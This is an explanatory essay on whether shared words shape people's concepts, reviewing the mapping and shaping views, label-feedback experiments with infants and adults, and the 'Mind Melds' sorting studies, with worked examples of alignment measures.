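# How shared words shape the concepts people learn, and whether AI trained on human language inherits them

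## What does it mean to say that words shape a person's concepts?

A concept is what a mind uses to treat different things as the same kind. A person's concept of a dog lets them recognize a poodle and a mastiff as the same kind of animal and expect both to bark. People who speak the same language mostly agree about which things are dogs, and philosophers, linguists and psychologists have argued for centuries about why. Some think people have much the same concepts before they learn any words, and then learn names for them. Others think that learning the names helps people form the concepts.

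Two children can use the same words correctly and still group things differently. Suppose both have learned the English words "car" and "truck". Each calls the neighbour's hatchback a car and calls pickups and dump trucks trucks. If each child then arranges a heap of toy vehicles without talking, one may sort them by size and put the pickup close to the hatchback, while the other may sort them by what they carry and put the pickup beside the dump truck.

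The idea that people come to think alike by sharing words, and that a machine could join them by reading what they write, contains three separate claims:

1. Learning and using words changes which concepts a learner forms.
2. Speakers who share words end up with roughly similar concepts because they share them.
3. A system trained on a human language acquires the human meanings of its words. (Call this the inheritance claim.)

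Each of these claims could be true without the next. The word "truck" might change two children's concepts but make them less alike, if it draws one child's attention to size and the other's to cargo. Shared words might also make people's concepts more alike without doing the same for a machine. Two children who learn "truck" already have similar eyes and hands and live among similar roads, so the word may only need to settle what their bodies and surroundings leave open. A language model, a neural network trained first to predict the next piece of text, starts with none of these similarities.

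The inheritance claim could be true even if the other two were false. If people's concepts matched before anyone spoke, human writing would still reflect those concepts, and a network might recover them from the text.

Some researchers hold all three. In *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) argue that the words in a vocabulary ensure that a whole community learns the categories behind them. They also argue that a powerful enough statistical learner, forced to predict the next word well, ends up with a model of "the world through human eyes". They name as opponents the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues, among others, who hold that language serves communication and that thought does not depend on it.

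### The mapping view and the shaping view

According to the mapping view, learners already have concepts and attach words to them. A child who learns "truck" can already tell trucks from other things and only has to find out which sound goes with them. The view's best-known defenders are the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologists Paul Bloom and Steven Pinker. Lupyan and Zettersten, in *Does vocabulary help structure the mind?*, call the position "cognitive priority" and report a common argument for it, that nobody can learn a word for a concept they don't yet have. On this view, concepts come from noticing real divisions in the world or from innate knowledge, and they match across people because people have similar bodies and surroundings. For instance, no human sees ultraviolet light, so no speaker's "blue" extends into it.

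According to the shaping view, learning and using words changes which concepts a learner forms. Its defenders include the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, the philosopher Andy Clark and the psychologists Dedre Gentner and Gary Lupyan. Vygotsky is associated with the idea that people turn verbal instructions inward and use them to steer their own behaviour. Clark suspected that some thoughts form around words the way an island can form around a mangrove. Most trees need land to grow on, but a floating mangrove seed can put down roots that trap soil and debris until an island forms around them.

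William James gave an older version of this idea in 1890, when he described someone learning to tell claret from burgundy. The two names differ far more than the two flavours do, and James thought the names help make the flavours seem "farther apart".

The dispute is about where people's concepts come from. Both sides accept that language can affect thought by using concepts a person already has, as when telling a driver that the road is icy changes what the driver thinks. In *How Language Programs the Mind*, Lupyan and Bergen (2015) claim that shared biology and a shared environment leave many possible sets of concepts open, and that a common language narrows the choice. The shaping view does not require a child to start with nothing. James granted that a name would do little for a drinker who could taste no difference at all.

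*Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) models a language as a pair of mappings between a finite set of concepts, *K*, and a set of words, *W*. A speaker who has concept *k* in mind says the word *L*(*k*), and a listener applies the inverse mapping, *L*⁻¹, to get back to a concept. The model assumes that members of one community learn identical sets and mappings, though according to the paper this is rarely strictly true. In this model, as on the mapping view, an intelligent creature that never communicates still learns *K* and lacks only the words and the mappings. On the shaping view, *K* depends partly on *W*, so a learner who grew up with different words would have a different set of concepts to map.

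In practice, the mapping and shaping views are not sharply separated. Lupyan and Zettersten, who argue for the shaping view, admit that researchers more often assume the mapping view than state it, though they do find explicit statements, such as Lila Gleitman and Cynthia Fisher's claim that meanings "arise independently of exposure to any language". *Mind Melds* (Suffill, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2024) counts Bloom among the mapping theorists, yet cites him for the point that the number of labels a learner hears can guide how finely they divide things up, which already gives words some influence on categories. A learner who hears two names for four-wheeled vehicles may settle on cars and trucks, while one who hears three may also separate coupes from sedans.

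Psychologists who study children also use "mapping" in a narrower sense, which is easy to confuse with the view. The mapping problem is how a child works out which of the many things in sight a new word refers to. In *The map trap*, Wojcik, Zettersten and Benitez (2022) accept that children have to solve this problem, but they object that researchers have treated solving it as the whole of learning a word. Someone can study the mapping problem without believing that children have the concepts before they learn the words.

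### Why correct use does not prove matching concepts

The English philosopher John Locke, in *Of Words*, the third book of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), argued that the words a person uses stand only for ideas in that person's own mind. For example, a child who has noticed only the shining yellow colour of gold means that colour by "gold". Someone more observant also means its great weight. A third person adds that it melts, and a fourth that it can be hammered into shape. All four use the same word for the same metal, but each can mean by it only his or her own idea.

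Locke observed that speakers assume their listeners attach the same idea to a word, but seldom check. They think it enough to use the word as others commonly do. Common use does constrain them, since listeners stop understanding a person who strays too far from it.

Locke's child eventually misapplies the word "gold" to the yellow in a peacock's tail. So a difference between two people's concepts can stay hidden through many ordinary conversations and then show up in an unusual case. Correct use of a word is evidence that two people's concepts are similar, and the evidence is stronger when the cases are more varied. But any two speakers have met only a small sample of the cases they could meet.

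In *Philosophical Investigations, Sec. 293*, Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined that everyone has a box nobody else can look into, and everyone calls the thing in their own box a "beetle". The boxes might hold different things, things that keep changing, or nothing, and people could still use the word. Wittgenstein concluded that the word would then not name a thing at all, because whatever is in the box "cancels out". He was arguing against the theory that each person learns the meaning of sensation words like "pain" by attending to a private object, not claiming that people's pains differ.

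Wittgenstein's beetle story shows that a community can use a word smoothly whatever each person has in mind, so smooth conversation cannot establish that their concepts match. Whether they match still matters because a concept, unlike the beetle, affects more than the use of its name. The two children with the toy vehicles reveal their different concepts as soon as they sort without speaking. A concept also guides what a person expects of a new object and which things they mistake for each other, and an experimenter can observe all of these effects.

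A good test of the shaping view therefore has to measure more than naming. In many studies, children only have to look at or point to the object that best fits a word, and Wojcik and colleagues argue that children know much more than this choice can reveal. They add that a toddler who grabs the right toy on hearing a word may have worked out which toy was meant without storing a lasting link between the word and the object.

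A researcher also can't infer people's concepts from their vocabulary alone. Malt and Majid (2013) note in *How thought is mapped into words* that the difference between a cup and a glass, or between cutting and breaking, feels obvious to English speakers, as if the words merely recorded it. Other languages divide up drinking vessels and acts of cutting and breaking differently. Either ordinary concepts depend heavily on language or names are a poor guide to them, and we can't tell which from the names alone.

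### Measuring how closely two sets of concepts match

If comparing use is not enough, the usual alternative is to compare how each person arranges a set of items by similarity. A representation is the internal state that stands for an item. In a neural network, it is a list of numbers that anyone with access to the network can read. In a person, researchers infer it from behaviour or recordings of brain activity. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) defines representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree.

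Representations from different systems usually cannot be compared directly. One network may describe a truck with 500 numbers and another with 4,000, and no number in the first list need correspond to any number in the second. A person's sorting of toys does not produce such a list. But all of them provide a distance between every pair of items, such as a truck and a bicycle or a truck and a car. If two systems respond to the same items, we can compare their distances pair by pair.

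Suppose speakers A and B each judge how similar a car, a truck, a motorcycle and a bicycle are to one another. The four items make six pairs, and we rank the pairs for each speaker from 1 (most similar) to 6 (least similar).

| Pair | Speaker A | Speaker B | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car–truck | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| car–motorcycle | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| car–bicycle | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
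| truck–motorcycle | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| truck–bicycle | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| motorcycle–bicycle | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The rank correlation is 1 − 6*S*/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *S* is the sum of the squared differences and *n* is the number of pairs. With *S* = 8 and *n* = 6, that gives 1 − 48/210, or about 0.77. A score of 1 means the speakers rank every pair identically, 0 means their rankings have no overall tendency to agree, and −1 means one ranking is the reverse of the other.

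A and B are fairly well aligned, but A thinks a car is most like a truck, while B thinks it is most like a motorcycle. The single score doesn't show this disagreement. A third speaker, C, ranks the pairs as A does except for swapping two distant ones, with car–bicycle at rank 6 and truck–bicycle at rank 4. C's correlation with A is also 0.77, but C agrees with A that a car is most like a truck. To find out where two people differ, we have to compare their rankings of the individual pairs.

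Six pairs are also very few. If B had ranked them at random, a score at least this high would still occur about one time in twenty. Experiments use more items. Suffill and colleagues had people drag 20 unfamiliar shapes around a screen and place similar ones near each other, which yields 190 distances per person, measured in pixels. They correlated each person's distances with those of every other person in the same experimental condition and averaged the results. They also transformed each correlation with Fisher's *z*, a standard formula that stretches the upper end of the scale (0.77 becomes about 1.02), so their alignment values are not plain correlations. This procedure let them test whether people who have heard names for the shapes arrange them more alike.

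### Features, and what distances leave out

When two people put the same items at different distances, it is often because they give weight to different features. A feature is a property of the input that a mind or network registers internally. For a person looking at vehicles, the features might include size, the number of wheels and the presence of an engine. An experimenter infers these features from which changes to an object affect what the person does with it.

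A feature in a network is usually a direction in the space of the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes as it processes an input. Suppose a toy network represents a car as (2, 0) and a truck as (2, 3), and the feature "carries cargo" is the direction (0.6, 0.8). We measure how strongly a vehicle has the feature by multiplying each of its numbers by the matching number in the direction and adding the results. The car scores 1.2 and the truck 3.6. The feature is a particular mixture of the two numbers, so neither number represents it alone.

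Speakers A and B could disagree because they compare the vehicles by different features. B might use size alone. If the truck sits at 0 on a line, the car at 2, the motorcycle at 3 and the bicycle at 4.5, the gaps between them reproduce B's ranking exactly. No arrangement on a single line reproduces A's ranking. That requires several features, and combining size, number of wheels and the presence of an engine is enough.

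The reverse inference, from matching distances to matching features, is not safe. Lupyan and Bergen cite people blind from birth, who judge the similarity of colours very much as sighted people do. They can report that purple is more like blue than like green because they have learned it from how others talk. The two groups would look well aligned on a distance measure, yet a blind person's concept of blue surely differs from a sighted person's, as Lupyan and Bergen say. The same problem applies to Locke's question of whether two people see the same colours. If one person's experiences were a rearranged version of the other's with every distance intact, the correlation between their distances would be 1.

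## How can hearing a word change what a learner notices?

Speakers A and B could rank the same vehicles differently because they gave weight to different features. Gary Lupyan's label-feedback hypothesis is an account of how a word could change those weights.

A label is a word or nonsense word that accompanies examples of a category. According to the hypothesis, a learner gradually links the label to the properties of the things it accompanies. When the learner later hears or thinks of the label, activity passes back along those links and makes the same properties stand out more in whatever the learner is looking at.

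Suppose a child often hears "truck", each time with a different vehicle in view. All the vehicles have a cargo bed, so the link between the word and cargo beds grows stronger every time. Most aren't red and most don't carry a ladder, so the word's links to red paint and ladders stay weak. When another truck drives up and someone says "truck", the word boosts the child's response to the cargo bed a lot and the response to red paint or a ladder only a little.

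Hearing a word may change what a learner notices more than hearing another sound that goes with the same category. According to the hypothesis in *Linguistic labels cue biological motion perception and misperception*, a sound always belongs to a particular member of the category, while a word leaves out what is peculiar to each member. For example, a bark comes from one dog and varies with that dog's size, but the word "dog" applies to dogs of every size.

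### A made-up example

Suppose a child sees two trucks, a red one without a ladder and one that has a ladder but isn't red. The child's response to each truck consists of three numbers, one each for its cargo bed, red paint and ladder. Of the many vehicles the child has heard called "truck", all had a cargo bed, three in ten were red and three in ten had a ladder. We can therefore set the strengths of the word's links to these features at 1, 0.3 and 0.3, and assume that hearing the word adds 0.3 times each link's strength to the matching number in the child's response.

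| | Cargo bed | Red paint | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red truck, no word | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Ladder truck, no word | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Added by the word | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Red truck, with the word | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Ladder truck, with the word | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.69 |

Cosine similarity is a common measure of how alike two such lists are. To calculate it, we multiply the matching numbers, add the products, and divide the sum by the lengths of both lists. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For lists like these, 0 means that the trucks have nothing in common and 1 means that their properties are in identical proportions. The similarity is 0.36/0.72, or 0.50, without the word and 0.9342/1.2942, or about 0.72, with it. With the word, the child also responds faintly as if a truck without a ladder had one.

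But a rise in similarity could also have a cause other than label feedback. The psychologist Vladimir Sloutsky has argued that young children treat a label as one more perceptual property of an object, like its colour. We can represent this by giving each truck a fourth number, 0.75, for the sound of its name, and leaving the other three as they were. The similarity again comes to about 0.72, although the child's response to the cargo bed hasn't changed. To tell the two accounts apart, an experimenter has to test whether the name changes how the child responds to the visible properties.

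### What names do for infants

Sandra Waxman and Dana Markow (1995) gave infants aged 12 to 13 months a series of toys from one category. With each toy, some infants heard a name, as in "Look, an avi!", and others heard a phrase such as "Look what's here!" The infants then got two toys, a new one from the same category and one from outside it. Infants tend to prefer what is new, so a preference for the toy from outside the category suggests that they saw the other toy as similar to the earlier ones.

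When the category was narrow, such as cows as opposed to dinosaurs, infants preferred the object from outside it whether or not they had heard a name. When the category was broad, such as animals as opposed to vehicles, only infants who had heard a name reliably preferred the object from outside it. Waxman and Markow called words "invitations to form categories" and suggested that they highlight what the members have in common. But they tested the infants after the learning was over, so they could not tell what the infants had looked at while learning.

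In *Labels Direct Infants' Attention to Commonalities during Novel Category Learning*, Althaus and Mareschal (2014) tracked infants' eyes as they learned. They showed 8- and 12-month-olds eight pictures of an invented object, the Timbo, for five seconds each. The Timbo's fluffy ball hardly varied between pictures, but its claw and shell varied a lot. Some infants heard "Look at the Timbo!", some heard "Look at this!", and some heard no speech. In a follow-up, another group of 12-month-olds heard a noise like a computer-game laser. All the infants then saw a new Timbo beside a near-copy that had part of a plant in place of its claw or shell.

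The 12-month-olds who had heard the name spent 62% of their looking time on the near-copy, and those who had heard "Look at this!" spent 64%, both reliably above the 50% expected by chance. The 12-month-olds who had heard either no speech or the laser noise were at chance, and so were all the 8-month-olds. So speech helped the older infants learn what a Timbo was, even when it didn't contain a name.

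The eye movements are better evidence for Waxman and Markow's suggestion. During the first four pictures, 12-month-olds in the name group looked at the ball more than those who heard no speech. They did so in the first second of each picture, before the recording reached the word "Timbo", so the effect must have carried over from earlier pictures. This is roughly what label feedback predicts if seeing a Timbo is enough to bring back the name or what the infant has linked to it.

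Althaus and Mareschal's comparison of names with silence holds up, but their evidence is weaker for the conclusion that only names draw attention to common parts so quickly. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as the early one between the name group and the "Look at this!" group about one time in seven. Over the full five seconds of each picture, the groups did not differ in how much they looked at the ball.

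Other experiments show that the names infants hear affect how they group pictures. Plunkett, Hu and Cohen (2008) used pictures that 10-month-olds split into two groups when they saw them in silence. The infants formed a single category when every picture came with the same name, but kept the two groups separate when each had its own name.

Fei Xu (2002) found that different names can help infants keep track of separate objects. Nine-month-olds watched two toys, such as a duck and a ball, come out from behind a screen one at a time and go back. The experimenter then removed the screen. Infants who had heard a different name for each toy looked unusually long if only one toy was there, which suggests that they expected two. Infants who had heard the same name for both toys, or a different tone for each, showed no such expectation.

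Some researchers doubt that names help infants at all. Robinson and Sloutsky (2007) showed 12-month-olds a series of cats and then a bear. The infants' preference for the new animal grew only if they had seen the cats in silence, not if they had heard a name or an unfamiliar sound with each cat. Robinson and Sloutsky proposed that sounds compete with pictures for an infant's limited attention, an effect called auditory overshadowing. Overshadowing could still help infants learn categories, since an infant who takes in less of each picture also notices fewer differences between the pictures.

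The Timbo results don't fit this explanation well. On a test that required noticing a small change in one part, infants who heard speech did better than infants who didn't. The laser noise was unfamiliar and should have been the most distracting sound, but it did no obvious harm. Althaus and Mareschal acknowledge that soft piano music played throughout every condition, so some overshadowing may have affected all the infants equally. Nobody has fully explained why the cat study came out differently.

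Words may also affect infants partly because infants respond to communication in general. Pomiechowska, Takács and colleagues (2024), in *The nature of label-induced categories*, point to earlier findings that the calls of other primates help infants form categories in the first four months of life. Older infants can learn from beeps if they have watched one adult answer another in beeps.

### Categories whose members have nothing in common

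In the toy example, the word strengthens a property that both trucks already have. Pomiechowska and colleagues asked what happens when there is no such property. An experimenter showed 9-month-olds six unfamiliar objects for a minute each, calling three of them *tacok* and the other three *bitye*, nonsense words that sound Hungarian. The researchers chose objects that didn't look alike and changed which ones shared a name from infant to infant.

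Afterwards, each infant watched pictures of four of the objects while electrodes on the scalp recorded brain activity. Three shared one name and the fourth had the other. Each object appeared equally often, so only an infant who had grouped them by name would see a common kind (75% of the pictures) and a rare kind (25%). Adults' brains respond to a rare kind of picture with a larger drop in alpha waves, a rhythm of about 8 to 12 cycles per second.

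The infants' brains did the same over the left side of the head. The effect appeared in 12 of 14 infants, and in 18 of 20 when the researchers repeated the experiment. They infer that each infant had set up some marker for the category that did not depend on what its members looked like. The experiment doesn't show whether the marker was the word itself or something nonlinguistic.

If Pomiechowska and colleagues are right, a name can strengthen shared visual properties and also lead infants to group objects that share none. But the infants might have grouped the objects partly by when they saw them, because the experimenter always presented the three objects with one name in a row before moving on to the other three. Showing another group of infants the objects in the same order without names would help to settle this.

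### Adults and the aliens

Lupyan, David Rakison and James McClelland (2007) tested whether names make a difference even to adults, who have plenty of practice at learning categories. Participants saw pictures of aliens and had to learn which to approach and which to avoid. After each choice, they were told whether they had been right. Some also got a nonsense name for the alien's kind, "leebish" or "grecious". The names were redundant, since the feedback had already told participants which kind of alien they were looking at.

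The participants who got names learned to tell the two kinds apart faster. In a second experiment, some participants learned where each kind of alien lived instead of what it was called. The location was just as informative as a name, but it did not speed up learning. The researchers concluded that names do more than supply an extra fact to remember.

This result is now in some doubt. Kaicher, Markman and Gwilliams (2026), in *Are Redundant Labels Helpful during Category Learning*, repeated the second experiment online, with spoken names, written names, locations or no extra cue. Names did not speed up learning. The original study's entry in FORRT's public register of replications, *Language is not Just for Talking*, lists no other attempt. One failed replication, run online and reported in a preprint, doesn't show that the original effect was a fluke. But the alien study is probably the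 best-known evidence that names help adults learn categories, and it needs further replication before researchers can rely on it heavily.

Names can also slow adults' learning. Brojde, Porter and Colunga (2011) found that names made categories based on texture or brightness harder to learn. A likely reason is that English nouns for objects mostly pick out things by shape, so a new name leads people to look at shape even when it is irrelevant. Hofer's *Linguistic Overhypotheses in Category Learning* describes a computational model that produces both effects. In the model, a name brings expectations about what kind of category to look for, which speed up learning if they are correct and slow it down if they are wrong.

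This would be a different mechanism from label feedback. In the toy example, the child attends to cargo beds because the child has heard "truck" used for things with cargo beds before. An adult who hears "leebish" for the first time has not yet linked the word to any feature, but may still have expectations about nouns in general.

### Words that people already know

Label feedback should be easier to detect with familiar words, since a speaker has had years to link them to what they name. In *Making the Invisible Visible* (2010), Lupyan and Michael Spivey flashed letters on a screen too briefly to see easily and asked people whether a letter had appeared. People were better at detecting a letter if they heard its name beforehand, but not if they saw the letter itself beforehand. Lupyan and Spivey proposed that hearing the name triggers feedback to the visual system.

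Mary Peterson and her colleagues object that such experiments show people the same words and pictures many times. Someone who has heard "em" before the same M twenty times may learn to look for one distinctive stroke and answer without seeing the whole letter. In *Semantic influences on object detection*, Xue, Wilson and Peterson (2025) analysed data from experiments by Skocypec and Peterson (2022) in which each participant saw every word and picture only once.

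In those experiments, participants saw a half-black, half-white rectangle for about a tenth of a second. The border between the halves traced part of a familiar object, such as a bell, on one side, and participants had to say which side. Before it appeared, they saw either the right word ("bell") or a wrong one. A control group saw no words.

The right word helped more when the object was upright than when it was upside down. Turning a picture over leaves simple features such as edges and curves in place, so if words worked by activating those features, the right word should have helped equally in both cases. A wrong word slowed people down only if it named something of the same broad kind as the object. Before a bell, "book" slowed people down, since both are artificial, but "fish" made no difference. Label feedback implies that a wrong word should do harm by activating the wrong features.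 Xue and colleagues would therefore expect "fish" to do more harm than "book", because a fish should have less in common with a bell.

Xue and colleagues model each decision as noisy evidence that builds up until it reaches a threshold. Right words made the evidence build up faster. Wrong words of the same broad kind raised the threshold, so people needed more evidence before they answered. The researchers conclude that words affect detection through a network of related meanings.

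These results are evidence against the idea that words affect how people perceive simple visual features, but not against the broader idea that words affect what people see. *Words affect visual perception by activating object shape representations* tests a version of the broader idea in which a word activates a representation of the whole object's shape. That version could explain why the right word helped more with upright objects, but it would still need to explain why "fish" did no harm.

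If a label strengthens the typical properties of a thing while someone looks at it, they should later remember the thing as more typical than it was. Lupyan (2008) showed people pictures of furniture and lamps and had them either name each one or say whether they liked it. They were worse at recognizing the pictures they had named than the ones they had judged. Lupyan proposed that naming had shifted the memory towards a typical chair or lamp, so that it no longer matched the picture. Other researchers replied that people think harder about an object when deciding whether they like it, and so remember it better. Poor recognition alone can't settle the question, because it doesn't show whether a memory has shifted or in which direction.

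Kelly and Heit (2014), in *Representational shifts made visible*, used colours so that they could measure the direction of any shift in memory. Participants saw a red or green patch for three tenths of a second and either named its colour or said whether they liked it. After a delay of half a second or five seconds, they saw a second patch and judged whether it was the same. When the second patch was different, its colour was one or two small steps closer to or farther from the most typical red or green.

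In all four of Kelly and Heit's experiments, people mistook the less typical patches for the original more often than the more typical ones. If naming pulled memories towards the typical colour, they should have made the opposite mistake, and mostly after naming. In the first experiment, people's score for telling the patches apart, where 0 means guessing, was 0.61 for the more typical patches and 0.32 for the less typical ones. So memory had drifted away from the typical colour, whether or not people had named the patch. Naming made people more accurate overall in one experiment and made no difference in the other three.

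The colour results contradict Lupyan's explanation of the furniture results, but Kelly and Heit do not reject label feedback as a whole. They suggest that naming a colour may direct attention to its hue, or that people apply colour words automatically, even when asked only what they like. The second suggestion could be right, but it would make the hypothesis hard to test, because no condition would be free of labels.

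### Why words may matter more for abstract concepts

Most of these experiments used things that look alike. Abstract categories are harder to learn because their examples can look different. Anger, for instance, can involve a scowl or a raised voice, or neither. Lindquist, MacCormack and Shablack (2015), in *The role of language in emotion*, propose that the word "anger" works as a "glue" that holds such different episodes together. They cite findings that people without access to the meanings of words like "disgust" and "fear" see posed faces as merely unpleasant. But those people may have lost the concepts along with the words, so the findings don't show that the words built the concepts.

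A simulation can at least show how a word could bind a learner's experiences together. In *Influence of language on perception and concept formation*, Henningsen-Schomers, Garagnani and Pulvermüller (2023) built a network whose layout follows the anatomy of the human brain. Its 12 areas represent parts of the cortex that handle vision, hand movement, hearing and speech. It learns by a Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together.

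The researchers trained copies of the network on ten concepts with three examples each. Every example switched on 12 neurons in the visual area and 12 in the movement area. For a concrete concept such as *hammer*, all three examples shared 6 of the 12 neurons in each area, which stood for features like a handle and a heavy head. For an abstract concept such as *democracy*, whose examples might be a parliament, a polling booth and a show of hands, no neuron was common to all three. In each area, each example shared 4 neurons with each of the other two and had 4 of its own. Half of the copies also received a fixed pattern for the concept's name with every example.

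The name makes a bigger difference to *democracy* than to *hammer* because neurons that are active together more often form stronger links. The neurons that all hammers have in common are always active together, so they connect with or without a name. For *democracy*, one group of neurons responds to both the parliament and the polling booth, and another responds to both the parliament and the show of hands. The two groups are active together only for the parliament, which is one example in three, but each group is active together with the name in two examples out of three. The name therefore forms a stronger link with each group than the groups form with each other, and it connects them indirectly.

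After training, the researchers presented the examples without names and measured how much more the network's responses differed between concepts than within the same concept. This difference, called categoricality, was moderate for concrete concepts and almost zero for abstract ones when the network had trained without names. When it had trained with names, categoricality was high for both and slightly higher for abstract concepts.

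| Change due to names, in the areas farthest from the input | Concrete concepts | Abstract concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between different concepts | +147% | +319% |
| Distance between examples of the same concept | −31% | −37% |

Names mostly moved the network's representations of different concepts further apart, whereas the toy example only showed how a name can bring the representations of two trucks closer together. Part of the added distance may be an artefact, because the distance measure tends to grow as more neurons become active, and a network that has learned a different name for each concept has extra activity that differs between concepts. The added distance could therefore reflect knowledge of how the names sound rather than a better grasp of the concepts.

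Henningsen-Schomers and colleagues reply that the concepts changed too. Some neurons that had responded to only one or two examples of a concept came to respond to all three, so the network treated a property of some democracies as a property of all of them. In the same way, the representation of the toy truck came to weakly include a ladder. The advantage for abstract concepts also depends on the assumption that their examples overlap only in pairs, and the researchers say this assumption still needs systematic testing in people.

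## Do people who share words come to share concepts, and how closely?

To test whether words bring people's concepts together, researchers have to give words to some people and not others, then see which group agrees more. In *Mind Melds*, Suffill and colleagues did this with shapes nobody had seen before.

### Talps and geks

The researchers drew two irregular outlines that were easy to tell apart but hard to name. They made 18 variants of each by randomly shifting points on the outline, so that some variants were close copies and others were loose ones. Each family of shapes was one category.

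In Experiment 1, the researchers randomly assigned 129 psychology students to three groups. Two groups began with a matching task. On each of 243 trials, a student saw one shape, waited a second, and picked the identical shape from a pair. The shapes came from two categories, and the wrong answer always belonged to the other category, so both groups got the same practice at contrasting the two. The label group heard "a talp" or "a gek" with the first shape, depending on its category. The no-label group heard a burst of white noise of the same length and loudness. The names didn't help students find the match, and both groups chose correctly about 98% of the time. The third group, the baseline, skipped the task.

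Everyone then arranged ten shapes from each category by similarity, in as many clusters as they liked. Most of the shapes were new to all three groups. In Experiment 2, 122 people did a shorter version online. Each shape was a set of scattered dots that roughly traced a circle or a square, so even people who heard no names could use two familiar concepts.

| | Label group | No-label group | Baseline group |
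|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: alignment | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Experiment 1: categoricality | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Experiment 1: people who made two clusters | 53% | 33% | 20% |
| Experiment 2: alignment | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Experiment 2: categoricality | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Experiment 2: people who made two clusters | 60% | 35% | 37% |

To measure categoricality, the researchers divided the average distance between shapes in different categories by the average distance between shapes in the same category, and took the logarithm. A score of 0 means the two distances are equal. A score of 0.65 means shapes in different categories are about 1.9 times as far apart as shapes in the same category, and 0.40 means about 1.5 times.

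In both experiments, people who had heard names agreed more on how to arrange the shapes than people who had heard noise. Chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand times in Experiment 1 and about once in fifty in Experiment 2. In Experiment 1, students who had seen the shapes hundreds of times without names agreed no more than students who had never seen them.

The agreement was small, though. The label groups' alignment averaged 0.20 and 0.35 on the scale that Suffill and colleagues used. Two people would score about 0.97 if they both placed any two shapes of the same category closer together than any two of different categories, but otherwise placed the shapes at random. Names therefore made people somewhat more alike but left most of their differences in place.

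The people in the label group also didn't share words in the usual sense, because half of them heard "talp" for the shapes that the other half heard called "gek". But the two names divided the shapes in the same place for everyone. In ordinary life, people mostly learn where a community draws such a line by hearing its words, so people who share the division usually share the words too. The experiment is evidence that the division matters, but it doesn't show that the sounds do.

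### Sharper categories or the same number of categories?

Names could have increased agreement in two ways. First, hearing two names suggests sorting the shapes into two piles, and someone who makes two piles will not agree very well with someone who makes five. Second, names could have made each category sharper, as the label-feedback hypothesis predicts. If hearing "talp" makes the features talps share more prominent, each talp looks more like a typical talp, and typical talps look much the same to everyone.

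Suffill and colleagues favour the second explanation. When they adjusted for the number of clusters people made, the label group's advantage in alignment did not change. In Experiment 1, it also remained among people who had made exactly two clusters. But when they adjusted for categoricality instead, the advantage over the no-label group vanished in Experiment 1 and shrank to about 0.02 in Experiment 2. The best predictor of how well two people agreed was the categoricality of the one who had sorted less sharply.

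An earlier report on the same 129 students, Suffill and Lupyan's *Verbal labels promote representational alignment even in the absence of communication*, supports this with a different measure. It counts how often two people put the same two shapes in one cluster, regardless of distance. Two people who each make two equal clusters will both put a given pair together a quarter of the time by chance, but only a sixth of the time if one of them makes three equal clusters instead. After the researchers corrected for this, the label group still agreed more than the others.

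These analyses still overstate the case for sharper categories. People who both keep the categories well apart are bound to score high on alignment, as the calculation with two careful sorters shows. Suffill and colleagues checked whether the two measures had to be linked and found that they did not. Simulated people who placed shapes at random showed no link, and two people could in principle agree perfectly by laying the shapes out in the same evenly spaced grid. But no real participants did that. Nearly all the strong agreement came from people who had separated the two categories, so when categoricality "explains" alignment, we mostly learn where in the arrangements people agreed.

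The two explanations also overlap. According to Suffill and Lupyan, people rarely mixed talps with geks whether or not they had heard the names, and the clusters in all three groups were about equally pure. Students without names more often split a category into several small piles. Splitting increases the number of clusters. It also increases the distance between shapes of the same category, and that greater distance lowers categoricality.

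Experiment 2 gives less support than Experiment 1 to the idea that names make people agree by sharpening their categories. The label group's categoricality was 0.66 and the no-label group's was 0.60, a difference that chance could easily produce. If the idea is right, the difference should have been clearer.

Suffill and colleagues also mention a brain-damaged patient whom Roberson, Davidoff and Braisby described in 1999. He had great trouble finding words but could see colours normally. When he arranged colours by similarity, his arrangements differed from other people's and from his own earlier ones. This fits the idea that names keep a person's categories stable enough for others to match them, but it is a single case, and the damage may have affected more than his vocabulary.

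### Weaknesses of the sorting experiments

The main weakness is the white-noise control. The no-label group heard the same noise with both categories, so the sound didn't help them tell the categories apart. The label group heard speech, and what they heard also marked the category, so two different tones might have worked as well as two names. Suffill and colleagues say that they did not design the study to compare names with other markers. Suffill, Pickering and Branigan had already argued in *When the Words Don't Matter* (2016) that labels can work as mere "anchors" for categories, without doing anything specifically linguistic.

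The shared noise seems unlikely to have led people to lump all the shapes together, since the no-label group sorted much like the baseline group in Experiment 1 and nobody in either experiment put all the shapes into one cluster. The noise also didn't obviously make people pay less attention. In Experiment 1, the no-label group was faster at the matching task than the label group (585 against 692 milliseconds). The label group might therefore have learned more because it looked for longer, but the two groups were equally fast in Experiment 2.

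The researchers also excluded 39 people from Experiment 1, all for failing to move every shape, and 65 from Experiment 2, more than a third of those who took part. Of those 65, 27 had done badly on the matching task or on checks that they were listening. The baseline group never did that task, so nobody could be removed from it for the same reasons. It may therefore have kept some careless people of the kind removed from the other two groups, which would make it look less aligned than it should. The comparison between names and noise doesn't have this problem unless the exclusions fell unevenly on those two groups.

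A sorting task can't fully separate what people see from what they think they should do. Suffill and Lupyan point out that some people use distance to show degrees of similarity, while others just make piles. Someone who has heard two names throughout the matching task might also guess that the experimenters want two piles. The vocabulary in this experiment also had only two categories, while real vocabularies have thousands, many of them nested.

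### Talking and trying to coordinate

People usually learn words from others who are trying to communicate something. In an experiment by Markman and Makin (1998), which Suffill and colleagues describe, pairs of people built LEGO models. Some pairs talked as they built and had to find ways to refer to pieces such as a white hinge with two dots. Others built the same models without talking. When everyone later sorted the pieces, the people who had talked were more consistent in which pieces they treated as similar.

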